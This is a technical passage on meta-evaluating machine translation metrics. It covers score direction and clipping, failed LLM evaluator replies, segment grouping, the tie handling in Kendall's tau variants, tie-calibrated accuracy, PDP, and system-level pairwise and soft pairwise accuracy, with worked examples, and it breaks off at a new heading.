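Another way to turn a penalty x into a score that rises with quality is to use 1/(1 + x), which turns 0 into 1, 1 into 0.5 and 9 into 0.1. The result lies between 0 and 1 and keeps individual outputs in the right order, so Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ and plain pairwise accuracy on the same outputs don't change. But the formula stretches differences between good outputs and squeezes differences between bad ones. In the example, applying it to the evaluator's scores lowers Pearson's r over the twelve outputs from 0.971 to 0.847. It also lowers tie-calibrated accuracy from 10/12 to 9/12, because that measure depends on the sizes of the differences.

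The effect on systems is less predictable. In the example, system-level r rises from 0.988 to 0.9997, which means little with only three systems. But inverting before averaging can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one system has penalties of 0 and 10 on two segments, and another has 4 and 4. The second system is better on mean penalty, 4 against 5. After inversion the means are 0.55 for the first system and 0.20 for the second, so the first ranks higher. One could argue that users prefer one perfect and one terrible translation to two mediocre ones, but that is a decision about what quality means, and nobody should make it by accident while changing the direction of a score.

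Clipping replaces every score beyond some limit with the limit itself. In *MQM-APE* (2024), a language model marks the errors, and the following formula turns them into a score that is already negated:

score = max(−25, −25 × critical − 5 × major − minor)

Here "critical", "major" and "minor" are the numbers of errors of each severity. The limit stops a long list of errors from producing an extremely low score. But an output with one critical error, one with five major errors and one with ten major errors all get −25, so the evaluator can no longer rank them.

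Clipping the gold scores also creates ties among them. If the penalties in the running example were capped at 5, the experts' scores on segment 4 would change from 6, 6 and 11 to 5, 5 and 5. The number of human ties would rise from three to five, which would raise the floor for tie-calibrated accuracy.

Clipping can still be useful in training. The z-scores in WMT's 2015–2020 ratings ranged from about −17 to 5, although most were between −1 and 1. When Juraska and colleagues clipped them to between −1 and 1 for MetricX-23, many scores ended up at the two limits. But the trained model's segment-level r for Chinese–English rose from 0.429 to 0.451, while its system-level r for English–German fell from 0.856 to 0.832. For MetricX-25, Juraska and colleagues stopped clipping the MQM penalties because human penalties for today's longer segments can exceed 25.

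The order of negating and clipping also matters. If a program negates the scores and then clips them to the range 0 to 25, every score becomes 0. Pearson's r is then undefined because its denominator is zero, and tie-calibrated accuracy is at its minimum.

Rescaling each annotator's scores separately preserves their direction, but it can change which of two outputs scored by different annotators has the higher score. Juraska and colleagues tried z-scores for the MQM data as well, and the resulting model's tie-calibrated accuracy fell from 0.608 to 0.597 for English–German and from 0.527 to 0.520 for Chinese–English. They suggest that the few annotators had each worked on different documents, so an annotator's average partly reflected the documents as well as the annotator's strictness.

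### Missing scores and failed replies

An evaluator that prompts a language model sometimes gets no usable answer because the model refuses, returns nothing, or produces a list of errors that the program can't read. If the program treats this as an empty list, a formula like the one in *MQM-APE* gives a penalty of 0, and the text being evaluated gets the same perfect score as one in which the model found no errors.

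*MQM-APE* covers 106,758 segments from WMT's 2022 data, and in a run of that size even a 1% failure rate would create more than a thousand false perfect scores. These failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because a model needs a longer reply to list many errors, and a longer reply is more likely to hit the length limit and break off. The worst translations may therefore be the most likely to receive a false perfect score.

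In the running example, suppose the evaluator's reply for system C on segment 4 fails and the program records 0 instead of 9.0. C's mean penalty drops from 4.6 to 2.35, which moves it from the worst system to narrowly the best, ahead of A at 2.375. This one failure lowers system-level r from 0.988 to −0.27 and plain pairwise accuracy from 8/12 to 6/12. Anyone who saw only these results would conclude that the evaluator was bad, although none of the judgments it made had changed.

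The software can introduce the same problem. In mt-metrics-eval, files of human scores may contain the entry "None" for a missing score, but files of evaluator scores may not, so developers have to enter a number instead. The toolkit also has a repair option that fills in 0 for missing outputs, which is a very bad score for COMET-22 but the best possible score for a negated penalty.

Marking the gap as "not a number" (NaN), the usual placeholder in numerical software, doesn't solve this. The toolkit's tie-calibration code removes "None" but not NaN. Any comparison with NaN is false, so the code counts the pair as discordant whenever the humans had a preference.

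An unexpected label can also keep an error from affecting the score. The converter looks up a weight for each error's severity and category, and uses 0 if it finds none. Its default list has no entry for "critical", so the worst errors get a weight of 0 unless the user adds a weight for them.

The safest approach is to store a list of errors, a confirmed absence of errors, and a failure as three different outcomes. The prompt can require an explicit statement when there are no errors, so that an empty reply is never counted as error-free. The program should retry failures. If some remain, it can leave out the affected segment for all systems. Dropping only C's output on segment 4 would give C a mean of 3.13 over the three easier segments, while the means for A and B would still include the hard one. If segment 4 is left out for all three systems, the evaluator's means for A, B and C are 0.83,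 2.0 and 3.13, and the experts' are 0.33, 2.0 and 4.0.

Leaving out segments has a drawback, because the remaining ones may be easier to judge. An evaluator that fails often is also less useful in practice, so the number of failures should be reported with the agreement figures. Some researchers may prefer to give failures the worst possible score. This penalizes unreliability, but it combines reliability and accuracy of judgment in one number. It can also make the evaluator seem more accurate than it is if failures happen mostly on bad outputs.

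### Checks before computing anything

Most of these checks take a few minutes, and none of them requires new human annotation.

1. For every file of scores, write down the range, the best value, and what 0 means. Do this separately for each language pair.
2. Look at the smallest and largest scores. A penalty scale with negative values, or a negated one with positive values, means that something has gone wrong.
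3. Count how many outputs have exactly the best score. If an evaluator gives far more perfect scores than the experts did, failed replies are one possible reason.
4. Count missing scores and failed replies for each system. A total over all systems can hide the fact that most failures belong to one of them.
5. Read the five outputs with the highest scores and the five with the lowest. A reversed scale is usually obvious at this point.
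6. Damage some good translations, for example by deleting a word that matters, and check that the evaluator's scores get worse. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* uses deliberate damage of this kind to measure how reliable evaluators are. Its results also show why the translations should be good ones: it is hard to make a bad output clearly worse.
7. Don't rely only on comparing the reference with itself. This should give an excellent score, but Juraska and colleagues found that their model needed artificial training examples before it learned to score a reference compared with itself above a machine translation. A failure on this test can be a weakness of the evaluator and not a wrong sign.
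8. Run the human scores through the whole calculation as if they came from an evaluator. Every correlation should be 1, and so should tie-calibrated accuracy and SPA. If a correlation is −1, the script negates only one side.
9. If the evaluator still disagrees with the humans, repeat the calculation with its sign reversed. A much better result is a reason to go back to the documentation and the individual outputs. It is not a reason to keep the reversed sign, because choosing whichever sign gives the higher correlation is the same as reporting the absolute value.

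## Measuring agreement on single segments

Once both sets of scores run in the same direction, researchers can measure how well the scores agree on single segments. The result depends heavily on which outputs they compare and how they handle tied scores.

### Which outputs to compare

Suppose N systems have each translated M segments, and hᵢⱼ and eᵢⱼ are the human and evaluator scores for system i on segment j. *Ties Matter* defines three ways to apply a measure of agreement f, such as Pearson's r or Kendall's τ:

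| Grouping | Calculation | Pairs of outputs in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | f over all N × M outputs at once | 66 |
| Group by item | (1/M) Σⱼ f(outputs for segment j) | 12 |
| Group by system | (1/N) Σᵢ f(outputs of system i) | 18 |

The groupings can give very different results because some source texts are harder to translate than others. In the invented data, every system did badly on segment 4 and fairly well on segment 3. Differences between segments account for 64% of the variance in the twelve human penalties.

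An evaluator can exploit this without using the translations. For example, an evaluator given only the source could predict the same penalty for all three translations of a segment: 2 for segment 1, 4 for segment 2, 1 for segment 3 and 8 for segment 4.

| Grouping | Pearson's r of the source-only evaluator |
|---|---|
| No grouping | 0.80 |
| Group by system | 0.94 |
| Group by item | undefined, because all its scores in a segment are equal |

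This evaluator can't tell any two translations of the same sentence apart, yet it scores well under two of the three groupings. It scores highest under grouping by system, because that grouping never compares translations from different systems.

The same thing happens on real data. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator that takes only the source as input and added it to WMT's 2023 Chinese–English results. Without grouping, its correlation with the human scores was 0.540, higher than that of COMET (0.396) or the prompted evaluator GEMBA-MQM (0.449). With grouping by item, the source-only evaluator dropped to the bottom of the ranking, and GEMBA-MQM rose from the seventh rank group to the first.

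Perrella and colleagues argue that pooling favors evaluators trained on human scores, because these evaluators can learn which features of a text usually go with low scores. For example, a model might give lower scores to every translation that contains many names. If sentences with many names are harder to translate, this raises the pooled correlation even though names are not errors. It doesn't help the evaluator compare translations of the same sentence, since these all contain the same names.

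Grouping by item doesn't test whether an evaluator can tell a good translation of one text from a bad translation of another, which a company needs if it wants to flag bad translations as they come in. Perrella and colleagues concede this. Grouping also leaves few outputs for calculating each coefficient, typically about 15.

WMT has changed how it groups segment scores several times. In the early years, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, so there were no individual scores to pool across sentences. Once annotators scored each translation separately, the organizers could compare any two outputs. They used no grouping in 2021 and all three groupings in 2022. Lavie and colleagues report that the official segment-level measure in 2025 grouped by item.

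### Why there are so many ties

In error annotation, most ties come from outputs with no marked errors, and the rest from penalties that happen to add up to the same sum. *Ties Matter* counted the ties in WMT's 2022 data, comparing only translations of the same source:

| Language pair | Pairs of outputs | Tied | Tied with no errors in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 120,000 | 53% | 40% |
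| Chinese–English | 197,000 | 42% | 32% |
| English–Russian | 138,000 | 44% | 29% |

Without grouping, the share of ties is lower (34%, 26% and 22%). This makes sense because an easy sentence often gets several perfect translations, and grouping by item compares these with each other. Dividing penalties by text length only reduced the English–Russian ties from 44% to 37%, because a penalty of 0 stays 0 whatever the length.

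Evaluators differ widely in how often they produce ties, where two translations get the same score. COMET-22 tied 1.3% of the English–German pairs. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied 70%, and MaTESe, which marks errors and adds up their weights, tied 72%. A measure that handles ties badly will therefore favor one type of evaluator, regardless of the quality of its judgments.

### How the versions of Kendall's τ treat ties

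To extend Kendall's τ to data with ties, sort the pairs of outputs into five groups:

- C: concordant
- D: discordant
- Tₕ: tied only in the human scores
- Tₑ: tied only in the evaluator's scores
- Tₕₑ: tied in both

Statisticians and WMT's organizers have combined these counts in at least six ways:

| Version | Formula | Tied by humans only | Tied by evaluator only | WMT editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
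| τ-a | (C − D) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₑ + Tₕₑ) | pulls τ toward 0 | pulls τ toward 0 | none |
| τ-b | (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₑ)] | pulls τ toward 0 | pulls τ toward 0 | 2021–2022 |
| τ-c | 2(C − D) / [n²(k − 1)/k] | adds 0 to the numerator | adds 0 to the numerator | none |
| τ-10 | (C − D − Tₑ) / (C + D + Tₑ) | ignored | counts as discordant | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| τ-13 | (C − D) / (C + D) | ignored | ignored | 2013 |
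| τ-14 | (C − D) / (C + D + Tₑ) | ignored | pulls τ toward 0 | 2014–2016 |

In τ-c, n is the number of outputs and k is the number of different values in the human or the evaluator scores, whichever is smaller. (*Ties Matter* prints this formula without the 2, which halves the result.)

None of these versions directly rewards an evaluator for recognizing that two translations are equally good. *Ties Matter* shows the consequences with six outputs whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The first evaluator scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it reproduces all six ties and reverses one pair. The second scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it misses all six ties but orders the other nine pairs correctly.

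| Measure | First evaluator (1 mistake) | Second evaluator (6 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| τ-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| τ-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| τ-c | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| τ-10, τ-13 and τ-14 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Share of pairs judged correctly, including ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The first evaluator is clearly better only in the last row. Under τ-10, τ-13 and τ-14, the second evaluator scores as well as one that reproduces the human scores exactly.

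τ-10 has the opposite problem when the evaluator produces ties, because it treats every one of them as a mistake or, at best, ignores it. MaTESe had a τ-10 of −0.459 on the English–German data. Breaking its ties at random raised this to about 0.15, although a coin toss adds no information about quality.

### Segments where τ is undefined

If humans give every translation of a segment the same score, C, D and Tₑ are all zero, and τ-b becomes 0/0. τ-b is also 0/0 if the evaluator gives every translation the same score. Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ are undefined in both cases too. Researchers usually leave such segments out of the average.

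This creates a loophole, because an evaluator that gives equal scores whenever a segment is hard to judge removes its hardest cases from the test. *Ties Matter* demonstrated this with Metric-X, a regression model from 2022, by rounding its scores into a few equal-width steps. The model's average τ-b rose substantially as more segments dropped out.

The loophole also affected an actual comparison, probably without anyone intending it. On English–German, MaTESe had a higher average τ-b than Metric-X (0.281 against 0.270), but its average covered 773 segments and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 segments, Metric-X had the higher average, at 0.296.

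Replacing undefined values with 0 would close the loophole, but an evaluator that correctly gives five perfect translations the same score would then unfairly get no credit for that segment.

### Tie-calibrated accuracy

*Ties Matter* proposes counting correct ties as correct answers:

accuracy = (C + Tₕₑ) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₑ + Tₕₑ)

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the evaluator judges as the humans did. It is defined for every segment, including those with only ties.

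The running example has 8 concordant pairs, 1 discordant pair and 3 pairs that only the humans tied, so the accuracy is 8/12, or 0.667. The evaluator can't do better than 9/12 because it never gives two translations exactly the same score. On segment 1 it predicts penalties of 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, which is practically a tie, but the formula counts the difference as a mistake.

Tie calibration corrects for this with a threshold ε, the largest difference that still counts as a tie. The algorithm finds it like this:

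1. List all pairs of outputs that the chosen grouping allows, and count C, D, Tₕ, Tₑ and Tₕₑ with ε = 0.
2. Sort the pairs by the difference between their evaluator scores, smallest first.
3. Raise ε to the next difference on the list. Every pair with that difference is now a tie for the evaluator, so move it to Tₕₑ if the humans also tied it, and otherwise to Tₑ.
4. Recalculate the accuracy and keep it if it is the highest so far.
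5. Continue to the end of the list, then report the highest accuracy and its ε.

There is one threshold for the whole data set, even when the grouping is by item. In the running example, raising it has the following effect:

| ε | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | 8/12 = 0.667 |
| 0.2 | A and B on segment 1 become a correct tie | 9/12 = 0.750 |
| 0.3 | B and C on segment 2 become a correct tie | 10/12 = 0.833 |
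| 0.6 | one concordant and one discordant pair on segment 3 become wrong ties | 9/12 = 0.750 |
| 1.2 | another concordant pair becomes a wrong tie | 8/12 = 0.667 |
| 2.0 | one correct tie gained, one concordant pair lost | 8/12 = 0.667 |
| 4.0 | every pair is a tie | 3/12 = 0.250 |

The best threshold is 0.3. The evaluator still misses one human tie, between A and B on segment 4, because its scores for them differ by 2.0. A threshold large enough to include that tie would turn too many correct preferences into ties.

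The counts also show what kind of mistakes remain. At ε = 0.3, the evaluator predicts two ties, both correct, but misses one of the humans' three. In the other ten pairs it prefers one output, and it is right in eight of them. On the 2022 English–German data, COMET-22 was better at recognizing ties than at ordering the other pairs at almost every threshold, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

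Sorting the pairs takes most of the computing time, and without grouping there can be hundreds of millions of them. In that case the program can search for ε on a sample. Using 10% of the pairs gave almost the same accuracy as using all of them.

Here is how the choice of measure affected four evaluators on the English–German data, grouped by item. Ranks are out of 18.

| Evaluator | τ-b | τ-10 | Tie-calibrated accuracy |
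|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4th) | 0.381 (1st) | 0.605 (1st) |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5th) | 0.366 (2nd) | 0.594 (3rd) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2nd) | −0.459 (16th) | 0.582 (4th) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.322 (1st) | −0.367 (15th) | 0.573 (6th) |
| Same score for everything | 0 (17th) | −1 (18th) | 0.534 (18th) |

The last row is worth reporting in any validation because it gives a baseline for the other accuracies. An evaluator that always answers "equally good" gets 0.534, and all the others score between that and 0.605 on the same data. On the 2024 English–Spanish data, where most translations were perfect, the range was only 0.680 to 0.689.

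A calibrated tie also differs slightly from an equal score. With ε = 1, scores of 1 and 2 are tied, and so are 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 are not. The method assumes that a given difference in score means the same thing everywhere on the scale, although most of the ties it adds are between high-scoring translations.

### Does the threshold favor some evaluators?

Tie calibration normally chooses ε on the same data used to compare the evaluators. Perrella and colleagues object that this favors evaluators with continuous scores. COMET-22's scores almost never coincide, so the algorithm can give it as many or as few ties as the data require. GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe add up error weights, so many of their scores already coincide. A threshold can add ties to such scores but can't remove the existing ones.

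Perrella and colleagues tested this by adding tiny random numbers to the scores of GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe. The numbers were too small to reverse any preference, so they only broke ties at random, which a fair measure shouldn't reward. The researchers then removed some of the tied or untied pairs from the 2023 Chinese–English data to see how the share of human ties affects the results.

With few human ties, the noisy copies did much better than the originals. With none, GEMBA-MQM would have come second to last and its noisy copy second. This is because a tie from the evaluator is always wrong when the humans have a preference, whereas a random guess is right half the time. The best threshold for the two original evaluators stayed at exactly 0 until 39% of the pairs were human ties. The real share in that data set was 24%, so the problem also affects real data.

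*Ties Matter* had already defended choosing ε on the test data, arguing that the threshold only makes different scales comparable, that every evaluator gets its own best value, and that other evaluations also optimize some settings on the test set. Choosing ε on older data instead works only if the old and new data are similar. For the regression model BLEURT-20, using a threshold from 2021 lowered the 2022 English–German accuracy by about 2%. For Chinese–English the threshold didn't carry over, probably because 23% of pairs were ties in 2021 and over 40% in 2022.

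Perrella and colleagues agree that separate data do not fully solve the problem. When they chose ε on data with a different share of ties, the evaluators with continuous scores were at a disadvantage instead. They still prefer separate data, but suggest it might be better to work out what a given score difference means for each evaluator and fix the threshold in advance.

The defense addresses overfitting, since a single number chosen from 100,000 pairs can't fit much noise, but it doesn't address the objection that the choice helps one kind of evaluator more than another. Anyone comparing the two kinds can repeat the noise test on their own data. If adding random noise improves an evaluator's accuracy, that evaluator was originally ranked too low.

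### Correlating the differences between scores

Like Kendall's τ, accuracy ignores the size of differences. Pearson's r takes it into account, but pooling the scores rewards evaluators for recognizing hard sources. If r is instead computed for each segment and then averaged, a segment whose translations are all perfect except for one with a minor error counts as much as a segment with disastrous errors, even though that one translation determines its whole coefficient.

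Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), introduced in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, avoids both problems. Each pair of translations of the same source has a difference in human scores and a difference in evaluator scores. PDP is the Pearson correlation between these two differences, computed over the pairs from all segments together.

The definition includes each pair in both orders, A − B as well as B − A. The average difference is therefore zero, and the formula becomes

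PDP = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

In the running example, counting each pair once, Σxy is 89, Σx² is 138 and Σy² is 66.32, so the correlation is 89/√(138 × 66.32), or 0.93. Counting both orders of each pair doubles all three sums, which doesn't change the result. An ordinary Pearson function given only one order returns 0.91 with the systems listed as A, B, C and 0.94 with A, C, B. The order of the list shouldn't matter, so both orders are necessary with this function.

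When every segment has the same number of translations, PDP can be computed more simply as the ordinary pooled r after subtracting each segment's average from its scores. A source-only evaluator gains nothing because this subtraction turns all its scores into 0. The formula is then undefined, and *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* sets the result to 0.

Small differences have little influence on PDP. The evaluator's one wrong preference is on segment 3, where the experts' penalties for B and C differ by one point, and that pair contributes −0.6 to a sum of 89. Small differences have more influence when Pearson's r is grouped by item. No two penalties in segment 3 differ by more than 2 points, but its coefficient of 0.50 lowers the average over all four segments to 0.84.

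Large mistakes, on the other hand, lower PDP sharply. Suppose the evaluator had predicted a penalty of 3.0 instead of 9.0 for C on segment 4, making the worst translation in the data set look like the best one for that segment. Tie-calibrated accuracy would fall from 0.833 to 0.667, but PDP would fall from 0.93 to 0.30.

### Does it work better on real data?

Nobody knows the true ranking of the evaluators, so *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* uses indirect tests. One is designed to show which errors most affect each measure. For each error category in the 2024 English–German data, the researchers built an artificial evaluator that finds all errors in that category and no others, then compared its scores with the full human scores.

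| Category | Errors | Average weight | Rank by tie-calibrated accuracy | Rank by PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 3,805 | 3.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Punctuation | 1,884 | 0.14 | 3 | 15 |
| Non-translation | 39 | 25 | 16 | 2 |

An evaluator that found only punctuation errors would do very well on accuracy, because even a penalty of 0.1 breaks a tie. Across all categories, the PDP results had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the average weight of an error, compared with 0.30 for accuracy. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of errors (0.66, compared with 0.40 for PDP). Both measures correlated about equally with a category's total contribution to the human penalties, its number of errors times their average weight (0.90 for accuracy and 0.88 for PDP). PDP therefore gives more credit for finding rare, severe errors, but that doesn't make it the more faithful measure overall.

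Another test used the 2023 data, which experts had annotated three times. It treated the second and third rounds as evaluators of the first, and these should presumably beat the automatic evaluators. For English–German, PDP ranked them first and second, while accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. For Chinese–English, PDP ranked them second and fifth, while accuracy ranked them seventh and eighth. This supports PDP only if human annotators are better judges than the best automatic evaluators, which is less obvious than it used to be.

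The researchers also added artificial errors to a set of human scores. PDP fell less than accuracy when they added random noise to every score, but more when they changed a single score to an extreme value. This seems a reasonable tradeoff, because outliers are easier to find and correct than general noise. However, it means checking the largest differences before trusting the result.

PDP also barely changed when the researchers raised all of one system's scores. They consider this a strength because system-level measures are meant to detect such favoritism.

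### Comparing two systems at a time

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* also correlates score differences, but separately for each pair of systems. It takes the difference between the two systems' scores on each segment and correlates the human differences with the evaluator's. It then squares each pair's correlation and averages the squares over all pairs.

The result estimates how much human annotation the evaluator can save. A value of 0.4 means that about 40% fewer annotated segments would give an equally precise comparison of two systems, assuming that many additional segments have evaluator scores but no human scores. In the running example, the correlations are 0.85 for A and B, 0.81 for A and C, and 0.95 for B and C, so the average of their squares is 0.76.

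Real evaluators do much worse, with average correlations between human and evaluator differences of 0.17 to 0.25 over six WMT data sets from 2022 to 2024. Correlating the scores of each system separately gave 0.27 to 0.43. Evaluators are evidently better at telling which texts a system translated badly than at telling which of two systems translated a text better. Correlating each system's scores separately therefore makes evaluators look more useful for comparing systems than they are.

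Unlike PDP, this measure ignores the average gap between two systems, because Pearson's r subtracts the mean of the differences within each pair. An evaluator therefore gets no credit for rating A above B on average, only for predicting on which segments A's lead is larger or smaller.

### Which measure for which use

| Use | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Judging any two translations of a text, including whether they are equally good | tie-calibrated accuracy, grouped by item |
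| Judging by how much one translation is better | PDP |
| Choosing the best of several translations | re-ranking precision |
| Removing bad translations from a collection | precision and recall at a fixed threshold |
| Reducing the amount of human annotation | squared correlation of differences, grouped by pair of systems |

Re-ranking precision comes from *Beyond Correlation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024). For each source, it is the fraction of the translations with the evaluator's highest score that humans also ranked highest. The order of the other translations doesn't matter, because the user never sees them. In the running example, the evaluator scores B, A, A and B highest on the four segments. The experts ranked each of these first or tied for first, so re-ranking precision is 1, although plain pairwise accuracy was 0.667.

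Filtering is different because it compares translations of different texts, so grouping by item would miss the point. Perrella and colleagues call a translation good if its MQM penalty is at most 4, which rules out any major error. Precision is the share of the translations the filter keeps that are good, and recall is the share of good translations that it keeps. They combine the two in a score that gives precision more weight:

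F = 1.5 × precision × recall / (0.5 × precision + recall)

The extra weight is there because a bad translation in a new system's training data usually does more harm than losing a good one.

Six of the twelve translations in the running example are good by this definition. If the filter keeps every translation with a predicted penalty of at most 4, it keeps all six, but also two with a major error. Precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and F is 0.82. With a limit of 2, it keeps exactly the six good ones. The evaluator predicts lower penalties than the experts gave, so the experts' limit of 4 is too high for its scores. None of the correlations would have shown this, because they don't depend on the scale of the scores.

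As with tie calibration, choosing the limit that works best on the test data shows how well the evaluator could separate good from bad under ideal conditions. To estimate how a filter will perform in practice, Perrella and colleagues choose the limit on an earlier year's data. This is the fairer test for this purpose because someone filtering a new collection has no human scores to choose the limit with.

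## Measuring agreement on the ranking of systems

At the system level, researchers compare human scores with evaluator scores, using one of each per system. WMT typically has only 10 to 20 systems per language pair, so a single unusual system or a few near-ties can noticeably change the result.

### From segment scores to a system score

A system's human score is normally the average of its segments' gold scores, so A, B and C in the running example get −1.75, −3.0 and −5.75. Most evaluators also average their segment scores, but BLEU and chrF traditionally count matches across the whole test set and divide once at the end.

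The two methods give different results because the second gives long segments more weight. In a simplified BLEU that only counts single words, let segment i have wᵢ words, of which mᵢ match the reference. With n segments,

whole test set: Σmᵢ / Σwᵢ

average of segments: (1/n) Σ(mᵢ / wᵢ)

Suppose all 4 words of a short segment match, but only 9 of the 36 words of a long one do. The score for the whole test set is 13/40, or 0.325, while the average of the two segment scores is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625.

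Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, compared the two methods on WMT's 2023 data. They report these system-level Pearson correlations with human scores:

| Human scores | BLEU, whole test set | BLEU, averaged | chrF, whole test set | chrF, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, 3 language pairs | 0.425 | 0.776 | 0.392 | 0.806 |
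| Plain ratings, 8 language pairs | −0.006 | 0.729 | 0.285 | 0.802 |

They conclude that researchers should stop scoring whole test sets at once. If they are right, much of the bad reputation of BLEU and chrF comes from combining segments the wrong way, since chrF averaged over segments comes close to BERTScore's 0.855.

But the gap is suspiciously large. Cavalin and colleagues also drew 1,000 random resamples of each test set, computed BLEU on each whole resample, and averaged the results. The average should nearly equal BLEU on the original test set, but the two correlated at only 0.53 across 492 sets of system outputs, and their means were 0.43 and 0.29. The whole-set scores also agreed with the resampled ones about as poorly as scores from a single segment did. A programming error that made the software score only one segment per test set could produce this pattern.

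WMT's 2025 results also suggest that the choice between whole-set and averaged scores matters less. Lavie and colleagues computed one system-level measure from whole-set scores and another from averaged scores. chrF got 0.783 and 0.789, and BLEU got 0.767 and 0.770. The two measures were not identical, but a difference as large as the one between 0.392 and 0.806 would probably still have shown up.

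Averaging existing segment scores makes the significance tests described below much faster, because they recompute system scores thousands of times. Lavie and colleagues average segment scores for every evaluator, although they acknowledge that this is technically incorrect for BLEU and chrF.

### Pearson's r and outlier systems

WMT measured system-level agreement with Spearman's ρ from 2007 to 2013 and mainly with Pearson's r from 2014 to 2020, according to *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024). The organizers gave up ρ because it treats every wrong ranking alike, whether the systems are close in quality or far apart. It was also unstable when systems were similar.

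Pearson's r is sensitive to outliers, which is especially harmful with so few systems. An evaluator that gives mean penalties of 4 to A, 3 to B and 2 to C ranks the three systems of the running example in exactly the wrong order, and its correlation with the human scores is −0.98. If we add a broken system D, to which both the humans and the evaluator give a mean penalty of 20, the correlation rises to 0.96, although the evaluator is still wrong about every comparison except the obvious ones with D.

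*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) warns that outliers can make a weak correlation look strong or hide a real one. As a possible example of the second problem, it cites BLEU's low correlations during most of 2006–2012, perhaps caused by strong rule-based systems in the test sets. These systems translated well but in words that differed from the reference, so BLEU scored them too low.

One remedy is to remove the outlier. In WMT's 2024 English–German data, one system had a mean penalty of 13.46, while the others ranged from 1.58 to 5.07. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) excluded it from the correlations for all language pairs. This works when the outlier is obvious, but in other cases someone has to choose a cutoff, and that choice can change which evaluator ranks first.

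The organizers brought back Pearson's r in 2023, averaging it with other measures. *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), which introduced the evaluator of that name, questioned the use of Pearson's r, especially at the system level. The organizers dropped it again in 2024, arguing that people use evaluators to rank systems or translations much more often than to approximate the human score.

### Pairwise accuracy

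*To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) proposed measuring exactly the decision that developers have to make, which is whether system A is better than system B:

pairwise accuracy = pairs of systems that the evaluator orders as the humans do / all pairs of systems

System-level pairwise accuracy is the plain pairwise accuracy used for segments, applied to system averages. Exact ties between these averages are rare enough to ignore, and without ties the accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's τ. In the example with the broken system D, the evaluator correctly orders three of the six pairs, all involving D, so its accuracy is 0.5. This describes the evaluator more fairly than the correlation of 0.96, although without D the accuracy would be 0.

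WMT adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021. The main weakness of this measure is that a tiny difference between systems counts as much as a huge one. If the human averages for two systems are 80.1 and 80.0, a new sample of segments could easily reverse their order, so whether the evaluator gets credit for that pair is almost random. *To Ship or Not to Ship* therefore also reports accuracy without the pairs whose human scores do not differ significantly. This removes the near-random results, but the remaining pairs cannot show whether the evaluator gives similar scores to systems that are about equally good.

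Pairwise accuracy is also coarse. With N systems there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 14 systems give 91 pairs and only 92 possible results. Most of these are far below what any reasonable evaluator gets. Thompson and colleagues found that the 21 evaluators in their 2022 English–German comparison all fell between 0.626 and 0.813 and had only 11 different values among them, with five evaluators tied at the same value.

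### Soft pairwise accuracy

Thompson and colleagues introduced soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) to replace this yes-or-no comparison with the comparison of p-values described earlier. A paired permutation test produces each p-value:

1. For each segment, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two systems' scores.
2. Calculate the difference between the two averages after the swaps.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
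4. Take the share of repetitions in which the difference was at least as large as the real one.

If the first system's scores are clearly better, almost no repetition gives a difference at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is near 0. If the two systems score the same, about half of the repetitions do, and the p-value is near 0.5. If the first system's scores are clearly worse, almost all do, and the p-value is near 1.

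SPA is the average credit over all pairs of systems i and j:

SPA = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ (1 − |pₕ(i, j) − pₑ(i, j)|)

where pₕ comes from the human scores and pₑ from the evaluator's. Rounding every p-value to 0 or 1 first would turn this formula back into pairwise accuracy. The difference is largest for uncertain pairs:

| pₕ | pₑ | Same system preferred? | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
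| 0.02 | 0.40 | yes | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | no | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | no | 0 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the humans are almost sure that the first system is better, but the evaluator only slightly favors it. The evaluator gets only partial credit because its choice may have been luck. In the second row, the two rankings disagree, but the credit is high because neither the humans nor the evaluator found a real difference.

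The running example has only four segments and therefore only 16 ways to swap the scores, so one can go through all of them instead of sampling:

| Pair | pₕ | pₑ | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4/16 | 6/16 | 0.875 |
| A and C | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| B and C | 2/16 | 3/16 | 0.938 |

SPA is 0.94, while pairwise accuracy is 1. With four segments, no p-value can be lower than 1/16 (0.0625), so even the difference between A and C is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

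An outlier has limited influence on SPA because a p-value can't go below 0 or above 1, however bad the system is. But a broken system still adds pairs that are easy to rank, as it does with pairwise accuracy.

### Is SPA better?

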